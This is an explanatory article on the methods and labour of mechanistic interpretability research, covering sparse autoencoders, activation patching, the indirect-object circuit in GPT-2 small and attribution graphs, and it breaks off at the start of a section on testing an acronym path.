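# How mechanistic interpretability research is done: labour, tools and checking

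## The steps of an interpretability project

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the network performs well, so nobody has designed those parts or read the resulting program. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. Saliency methods, an older approach, related a model's outputs to its inputs but gave little insight into what happened in between.

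*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a cycle in which researchers break a network into components, propose a description of what each component does, and test the description. When a test fails, they change either the description or the way they divided the network. Researchers usually study transformer language models, and the steps are hard to follow without some knowledge of a transformer's parts.

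### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. It begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token of the input. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the list has 512 entries. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to:

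hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

Here hˡ is the stream at one position after layer l, aˡ is what the layer's attention heads add, and fˡ is what its feed-forward sublayer adds.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head computes a query, which is a short list of numbers, and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, determine how much of each position's content the head copies into the current position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The units in the middle are the neurons, and the number each produces is its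 activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any number or list of numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little, and researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one. Because the stream is a running sum, the logit difference is also a sum of each component's direct contribution, apart from a normalisation step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probabilities partly for that reason.

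A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. It can be as small as two attention heads. In the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", one head records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer uses that information to raise the logit of "urs".

### Why neurons are hard to read

The neuron seems a natural unit to study, and researchers have found some that seemed to stand for one thing, such as sentiment or French text. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Rai and colleagues describe a neuron that is active on both French and Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that stands for one property of the input or of the coming output. *Toy Models of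 Superposition* (2022) reported that neurons matching a single feature seem rare in large language models, though researchers still dispute how hard neurons are to interpret.

The same paper proposed an explanation called superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, so the extra features must overlap. For example, three features, A, B and C, can be set 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only A is present, at strength 1, reading along A's direction gives 1 and reading along B's or C's gives −0.5, which the network can remove with a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features seldom occur together. *From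 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues think it is unclear whether it is true or merely useful, and they point out that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Some features need more than one dimension. Rai and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two. The idea that each feature is a direction is at best a useful approximation, according to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026).

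### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

If the hypothesis holds, a researcher could hope to recover the overlapping directions by searching for a large set of them from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that does this search. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation x goes through two steps:

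c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

ReLU is the function that turns negatives into zero. The list c holds the strength of each feature, f₁ to fₙ are the feature directions (the rows of M), and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. There are more features than entries in x. At a ratio of two to one, which Cunningham and colleagues used, a stream of 512 numbers yields 1,024 features. Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small:

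loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, which is the total feature strength multiplied by α, a number the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activation, since it has more than enough features to do so. With the penalty, switching on a feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose that switching on one more feature at strength 2 cuts the squared error by 0.3. At α = 0.1 this adds 0.2 to the penalty, so the feature is worth having. At α = 0.2 it adds 0.4, so the feature stays off.

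Because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, it also lowers the values of features that are present. Later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to produce a layer's output from its input, also through sparsely active features.

No autoencoder reconstructs the activations exactly, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, in which researchers replaced the activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Any account built on the features omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The basic method has lasted nonetheless. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes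 it in nearly the same terms, with the language model frozen while the autoencoder trains on its activations.

### Choosing a behaviour and building matched prompts

Rai and colleagues describe one workflow for studying features and another for circuits, and a full project uses both. A person first chooses a behaviour, and a program then measures how reliably the model shows it, because a model that performs a task badly may have no consistent mechanism to find. Sharkey and colleagues object that researchers have chosen tasks because they are easy to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary behaviour would be to study.

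The researcher then writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The choice of pairs matters more than it may seem, because later comparisons detect only what differs within a pair. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version picks out the parts that handle language, but may not reveal those that recall facts. To find what determines which fact the model recalls, one would compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

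A program can also alter the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a similar word. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with word swaps, which produced a peak that hardly stood out. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swaps of equal length so that positions in the two prompts line up.

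For some kinds of model, the pairs already exist. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Its users pair the preferred and rejected answers to the same question. If the answers differ in length, the program copies activations only along the stretch that both share.

### Recording, splitting and labelling

Before recording activations, researchers have to decide which parts of the model to treat as separate units. One common choice for GPT-2 small is to treat its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward sublayers as 156 nodes. The study that traced how the same model identifies indirect objects left out the feed-forward sublayers, so it could not find their role. Once the parts are chosen, a program runs the model on each prompt and stores the activations at those places.

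Splitting the activations into features is optional, since many projects work with whole heads. A researcher who wants features chooses the layer, the size of the dictionary, the penalty α and the training text, and a program then fits the autoencoder. The choice of text matters. Sharkey and colleagues report that, in one case, autoencoders trained on general text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. A researcher who already has a property in mind can instead train a probe, a simple classifier for detecting the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

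A fitted feature starts as a numbered direction with no label. To help a person label it, a program collects the passages on which the feature is most active and the output tokens whose logits it raises or lowers. The person then looks for what they have in common. Researchers must also decide how strictly to judge whether a feature is interpretable. Rai and colleagues quote one rubric in which raters mark a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explains at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, is stricter and requires a feature's values to correspond to the presence or absence of one concept.

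Language models can write the labels too. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from sample passages. A model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Among the labels for the first five features in one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11 and so failed to predict its feature's activity. They also tested some features by their effects. When they removed one that was active on apostrophes, the token whose logit fell most was "s", as expected if the feature helps the model write words like "let's".

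### Tracing the circuit

Labels based on the passages where a component is active rest on correlation. To learn which components cause the behaviour, researchers change an activation during a run and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, in either of two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising.

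| Intervention | Prompt the model runs on | What the program inserts | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zeros | The behaviour needs the component, or zeros are a value the model never meets |
| Mean ablation | Clean | The component's average over many prompts | The behaviour needs what is particular to this prompt |
| Noising patch | Clean | The activation from the altered prompt | The activation is necessary to keep the behaviour |
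| Denoising patch | Altered | The activation from the clean prompt | The activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, at least in part |

Take an invented case of denoising. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the altered one is "The Louvre is in", and the measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the altered one. The program now runs the altered prompt again, overwrites one head's output with the output it stored from the clean run, and gets a difference of 1. Zhang and Nanda scale such results so that 0 means no better than the altered run and 1 means full restoration:

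(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3 / 6 = 0.5

The patch restored half of the effect. On this pair of prompts, then, the head's output carries enough information about the landmark to switch the model from favouring Paris to favouring Rome. Damage alone could not have caused this switch. A patch that damaged the model until it scored the two cities equally would bring the difference to 0, which is one third restored under the formula, but it would not put Rome ahead.

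Scores from different components need not add up to one, because a later component's stored output already contains whatever this head passed on to it, so the score does not mean that the head is responsible for half of the effect. The separate logits are needed to tell whether the logit of "Rome" rose by 3 or that of "Paris" fell by 3. Patching also misses parts that treat both prompts alike, such as any that register that the answer is a city. The score also depends on the metric. If the two cities shared all the probability, the patch would raise the probability of "Rome" from 0.12 to 0.73, compared with 0.98 in the clean run, and would score 0.71 when measured by probability.

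The head might also turn out to be unnecessary. If two heads can each supply the landmark, denoising either one has an effect, but noising only one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, noising either one has an effect, but denoising only one restores nothing. Real models contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was.

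A program repeats the patch for every node, so the 156-node version of GPT-2 small needs 156 runs for each pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then patching single components, and finishing with path patching, which tests a connection by letting a change reach only one chosen later component. For large models, a shortcut called attribution patching approximates the effect of every node from two forward runs and one backward pass. Another program, ACDC, tests connections one after another and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold the researcher sets. If the nodes are features, this step may produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

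None of these programs explains what the surviving parts do. A researcher might notice that a head lowers the score of whatever token it attends to, guess that the head suppresses copying, and test the guess by disabling the head to see whether the suppression disappears. Sharkey and colleagues describe this stage as the least formulaic, with researchers going back and forth between intuition and custom-built experiments until they are satisfied. In January 2025 they wrote that programs could already label features and search for relevant components, but could not describe what a circuit's parts do.

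### Testing the whole circuit and writing it up

Patching single components suggests a circuit, but testing the whole circuit requires patching many components at once. The researcher assembles a wide range of prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. The program then replaces every activation outside the proposed circuit with one from an altered prompt and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The result shows how faithful the circuit is, meaning how closely it matches the full model. Rai and colleagues list two further checks, minimality and completeness. A circuit is minimal if every part is needed, and complete if it and the full model still behave alike when the program knocks out random parts of the circuit in both.

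How much of a model's performance a circuit should recover is still a matter of judgement. Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of the performance with 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent with a tenth of them. They also warn that some attention heads consistently push against the right answer. A circuit that omits these heads and half of the helpful ones can match the full model's score while missing much of its mechanism. In 2024 they called this an unsolved problem.

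When writing up the results, the researcher decides how broad a claim to make. Patching supports claims only about the kinds of prompt tested. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping all results in one large table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each measure, so that disagreements between measures stay visible. Sharkey and colleagues observe that published papers rarely show the rounds of failed guesses that came before the final description. They add that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they attribute the lack of thorough checking to the time and mental effort it takes, though they don't give a figure in hours.

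## Case reports: circuits traced by hand

In the field's early years, researchers did most of this work by hand. The published accounts of two projects describe the process in enough detail to follow. One, from 2020 and 2021, explained a family of neurons in an image classifier. The other, from 2022, explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence.

### Curve detectors in an image classifier

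In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying a network neuron by neuron, and asked what would emerge if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. The six researchers worked at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with about 10,000 neurons. They wrote that they had already spent thousands of hours studying single neurons, and that this had convinced them that people could understand a typical one. They did not break the total down by person or by neuron.

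Many researchers thought earlier studies had misread the neurons that seemed to represent something. Olah and colleagues answered with detailed evidence about one family of neurons, the curve detectors. These neurons are in an early layer and respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation.

| Evidence | What the researchers did and found | What it counts against |
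|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | A program adjusted an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and curves appeared | The neuron fires on something that merely tends to accompany curves |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that made the neuron fire strongly showed curves at the expected orientation | The neuron responds to curves only in artificial images, or has a common second trigger |
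| Synthetic examples | They drew curves on various backgrounds, and the neuron fired only near its own orientation and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | The neuron detects lines, corners or backgrounds |
| Joint tuning | They rotated photographs, and as one neuron stopped firing the next in the family started | The neurons detect unrelated things |
| Feature implementation | They read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neuron | The neuron has a second strong cause of firing |
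| Feature use | They found that later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces | The network uses the neuron for some other purpose |
| Handwritten circuit | They set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original | The explanation omits something essential |

The weights were surprisingly easy to read. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights that covers a patch of the image. When the two detectors share an orientation, the large positive weights form a curve across the grid, so the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up along that path. When their orientations are opposed, the weights along the path are negative. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared their hand-built detectors with the trained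 ones on drawn curves and found that they roughly matched across a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues accept that the neurons could have another trigger that is rare or weak. They also could not explain many of the smaller weights. InceptionV1 also contains polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, which are much harder to trace. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to split some of these neurons into clearer features.

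Programs could generate the images and measure the responses, but people had to judge what the images showed. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into four groups. After looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team had expected to understand the whole family of about ten neurons in a week, but they spent months on it. They had guessed its basic function at first glance, so most of the labour went into checking the guess and filling in the details.

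The work also depended on a division of labour. Olah began tracing neurons through their weights in 2018 and wrote several of the tools, Cammarata did the detailed work on curves, and Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the software infrastructure.

### A sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) moved from images to text in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to predict "Mary", the indirect object, and avoid "John", the subject.

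A program generated the prompts from 15 templates, a list of 100 first names, and short lists of places and objects that the team had written. Every inserted word was a single token, so positions lined up across prompts. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A difference of this size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two on 99.3 per cent of prompts, but its average probability was only 49 per cent because other words could also follow.

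For the altered prompts, the program kept the template and inserted three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Robert went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name occurs twice, so nothing marks either of the earlier names as the answer.

### Path patching

If a researcher patches a head in the ordinary way, the change spreads through every later part of the model. The result does not reveal whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It takes four runs of the model to test one head and one destination, which can be the output or an input to another head:

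1. The program runs the altered prompt and stores the activations.
2. It runs the original prompt and stores those too.
3. It runs the original prompt again, gives the chosen head its output from the altered prompt, and holds every other head at its original output. It then records what reaches the destination.
4. It runs the original prompt a last time, inserts only the recorded value at the destination, and lets everything after that point recompute.

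The program compares the logit difference in the last run with the original one and averages the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. If the difference falls, the head was helping the model through that route.

### Working backwards from the output

The team started at the output and looked for heads that affected it directly. They found only a few, all in the last layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. Here, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

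At the final word, the three helpful heads directed most of their attention to the right name, and the researchers guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's weights as if the head attended only there, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called these three heads name mover heads. The two harmful heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, so the team called them negative name mover heads.

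The team next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries. Patching out the influence of these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The team named the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

These four heads attend mainly to the second "John", but the researchers did not know what information they passed on. It could be the repeated name itself or the place where that name first occurred. They built six sets of prompts in which each kind of information was correct, reversed or, for the name, unrelated, and patched the heads' outputs from each set. A simple sum fitted the results, with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

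logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. Name is 1 when correct, 0 when unrelated and −1 when the two names are swapped. Reversing the position alone should therefore give −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Both values are negative, which means the model ranks the wrong name higher. Most of the heads' effect comes from passing on a pointer to the earlier "John", and less comes from the name.

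Another search traced the pointer to heads that act at the second "John". Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which complete "Dursley" from an earlier occurrence, and they attend to the word after the first "John". The table shows what all 26 heads do in the example sentence, roughly in the order they act.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
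| Previous token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
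| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Varies, often "Mary" | Takes over if the name movers fail |

In short, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

The researchers did not expect to find backup heads. They had knocked out all three name movers to check that they had found them all, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. A new round of path patching showed that other heads had taken over their function.

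### Where the work needed judgement

The searches were mechanical, and easier to automate than the choices around them, such as which destination to trace back from. Once a researcher has chosen a destination, a program can test every earlier head and rank the results, and programs such as ACDC have since automated more of the search.

The team knocked out a head by replacing its output with an average. In an early version of the study, they averaged over the ordinary prompts. Those prompts all contain a repeated name, so the average still carried the information that some name occurs twice, and knocking out the heads that detect repetition seemed to have little effect. The team switched to averaging over the three-name prompts, separately for each template so that the grammar stayed the same.

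The researchers next searched for heads that influence the name movers' queries. Heads can also influence the name movers' keys and values. The researchers set the values aside because they had already shown that the name movers copy what they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that little at that position could yet be specific to the task.

Sorting the heads into classes also took judgement. Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and another attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it. The team included those eight because their effect was above 2 per cent, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. The conference listing for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads in seven classes, so the size of the circuit differed between versions of the paper.

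A researcher at Redwood Research, the AI-safety organisation where the authors worked, described the routine as a loop. You notice something odd, form a vague idea of what a part of the model does, devise a test, and learn that "I was kind of right but also kind of wrong". The researcher found it easy to form hunches but hard to design good tests, because a test that is too crude can reject a partly correct idea.

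### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then asked whether the 26 heads account for the whole behaviour. Let M be the full model, C the circuit with every attention head outside it mean-ablated, and F the average logit difference. The feed-forward sublayers keep working in C. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K also knocked out.

The faithfulness test compares the circuit with the full model:

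|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the model's score, leaving a gap of 13 per cent. A smaller gap is better, though such figures depend on how the experimenter performs the ablation.

Suppose, however, that a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. To catch this, the completeness test knocks out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and requires the two to stay close for every choice of K within the circuit:

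incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If a circuit includes only one of two routes that do the same job, knocking out that route breaks the circuit but leaves the model working. The team therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and measured the gap between their logit differences. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the team sampled them. The gap stayed small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then had a program build sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, and the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

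The minimality test checks for passengers. For every head v, the researchers have to find some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

For instance, removing head 8.10 when the other three S-inhibition heads were already gone lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. The head's score is the size of that drop, 0.77, which is 22 per cent of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Two of the backup heads scored only 0.04, about 1 per cent. The researchers counted that as enough, which is a generous standard.

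For comparison, the team tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the less complete circuit. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the deliberate search.

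The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the opening words about John and Mary, the model preferred "John", the wrong name, as the recipient on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase. One author thought of these examples in about an hour. The result supports the researchers' account of the circuit, but they concede that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

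### What the circuit left unexplained

The team never worked out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", the step that connects detecting the repetition to acting on it. They also did not investigate how the induction heads, which usually predict the next token, come to supply a pointer. For lack of time, they skipped several checks of the weights of the induction and duplicate token heads. They suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

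The feed-forward sublayers also matter. Knocking out the first one reversed the model's preference between the names. Knocking out any other on its own had little effect, but knocking out all the others together brought the average logit difference down to −1.1. Some necessary work is therefore spread across these other sublayers.

Average accuracy also hid failures on particular names. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the researcher ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all 9 million prompts that the original lists allow for one of the two name orders. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa. The task is still in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. That study may score answers differently, since the original 99.3 per cent counts only whether the model prefers the right name to the wrong one.

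In 2022 it was also unclear how far the circuit extended to other models. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names.

### What case reports can show about labour

A detailed report shows which steps people had to take and where their first ideas failed, but it is much less useful for estimating how much labour the work took. Wang and colleagues were a team of five, and their paper does not give the total hours they worked. In October 2022 Redwood announced a programme for 30 to 50 people to do more work of this kind, for at least a month each, with no experience of interpretability required. One day of the training week was for replicating some of the indirect-object results. The organisers evidently expected newcomers with prepared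 software to repeat part of the work quickly, but the time saved is unknown because nobody has published how long the original took.

A few case reports cannot show how often such projects succeed. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the indirect-object circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. Researchers mostly leave abandoned projects unpublished, so the number of attempts behind these few successes is unknown.

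The successes also came from the kind of easily studied task that Sharkey and colleagues warn about. Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's five authors, acknowledged this in Redwood Research's announcement and suspected that behaviours with a simple algorithm behind them are the exception. The announcement also mentions Redwood's early work on how a model chooses between "is" and "was", which had not produced a neat circuit. The early results pointed to a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that this was closer to what language models mostly do.

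## Case reports: reading attribution graphs

The indirect-object study involved a long series of searches, each designed around the result of the last, and its units were whole attention heads. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method in which a program first maps the connections between features on a single prompt, and people then read the map. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it mainly to an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

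### The cross-layer transcoder

Before anyone can draw a graph, a program has to train a second network to supply the features. An ordinary transcoder imitates the feed-forward sublayer of one layer. A cross-layer transcoder imitates all of these sublayers together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and of every later one:

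cˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D(1,l)c¹ + D(2,l)c² + … + D(l,l)cˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, and Eˡ is the matrix through which that layer's features read it. The list cˡ holds the strength of each feature. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values alone. D(k,l) is the matrix through which the features of layer k write to layer l, and ŷˡ is the imitation of the real feed-forward output yˡ. Training makes this quantity small:

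loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(s · ‖dᵢˡ‖ · cᵢˡ)

As in a sparse autoencoder, the loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error. In the penalty, dᵢˡ stands for all the output weights of feature i in layer l, and the researcher sets λ and s. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty, unlike the simple autoencoder's, hardly grows once a feature is strongly active.

Features that write to many layers give shorter explanations. Models often repeat the same information across layers, and separate transcoders learn a near-copy of the same feature for each one. Using a transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

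The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which 235 were active. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the research model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

### From the transcoder to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues make what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's reconstructions for the real feed-forward outputs and leaving the attention heads unchanged. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original gave the correct token a probability below 80 per cent, to exclude tokens that are trivial to predict. The figure would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

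The replacement model gives a different output from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining any one answer, so the program corrects it separately for each prompt. It runs the original model, records how far each reconstruction was off, and adds the difference back as a constant error term. It also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from that run. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

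The freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The nodes of the graph are the active features at each position, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = cₛ × w(s→t)

where cₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. The edges entering a feature add up to its value before the threshold. In an invented example, a source with activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, another source contributes −0.5, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 1.0, and if the target's threshold is 0.6, the target is active at 1.0. Error terms have no incoming edges, so any path that leads back to one stops there.

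Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the program ignores the signs and rescales the edges entering each node to add up to one. The example's 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become shares of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If the target in turn supplies half of the input to the answer, the first source gets an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by that path. With all the shares in a matrix A, and I the identity matrix, the influence over paths of every length is

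B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer, then does the same for edges with a threshold of 98 per cent. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues call their measure of that share completeness, though it differs from the knockout test of the same name in the indirect-object study. Their measure estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors, and counts everything pruned as error. They give four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

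| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They describe the default as arbitrary. They picked it by hand so that the graph would keep the important paths and still be small enough for a person to read.

### Reading the graph of an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain how to read an attribution graph with a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". They made up the organisation, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. The model treats "DAG" as a single token, so the graph has to account for only one prediction.

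A researcher opens the pruned graph in an interactive viewer. Selecting a node shows its feature's sample passages, output tokens and strongest connections. Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label, because the early ones mostly respond to particular words and the late ones mostly promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researcher has to weigh the passages, the promoted tokens and the neighbouring nodes together. The team sometimes started from labels written by a program, but generally found those written by people more reliable.

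The reader next merges features that have the same function on this prompt. The team calls these groups supernodes. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features, so the reader treats them as one. The team tried clustering programs for this step, using the features' output weights or their connections in the graph, but none produced all the groupings needed for the explanations.

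With the supernodes in place, the reader can propose a path. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in its proper place in the acronym. These lead to features for "DA" and for the whole of "DAG", and then to the answer. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, raise the answer's logit directly. "National" contributes almost nothing in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters by influencing where the attention heads attend, which the graph does not show.

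### Testing the path

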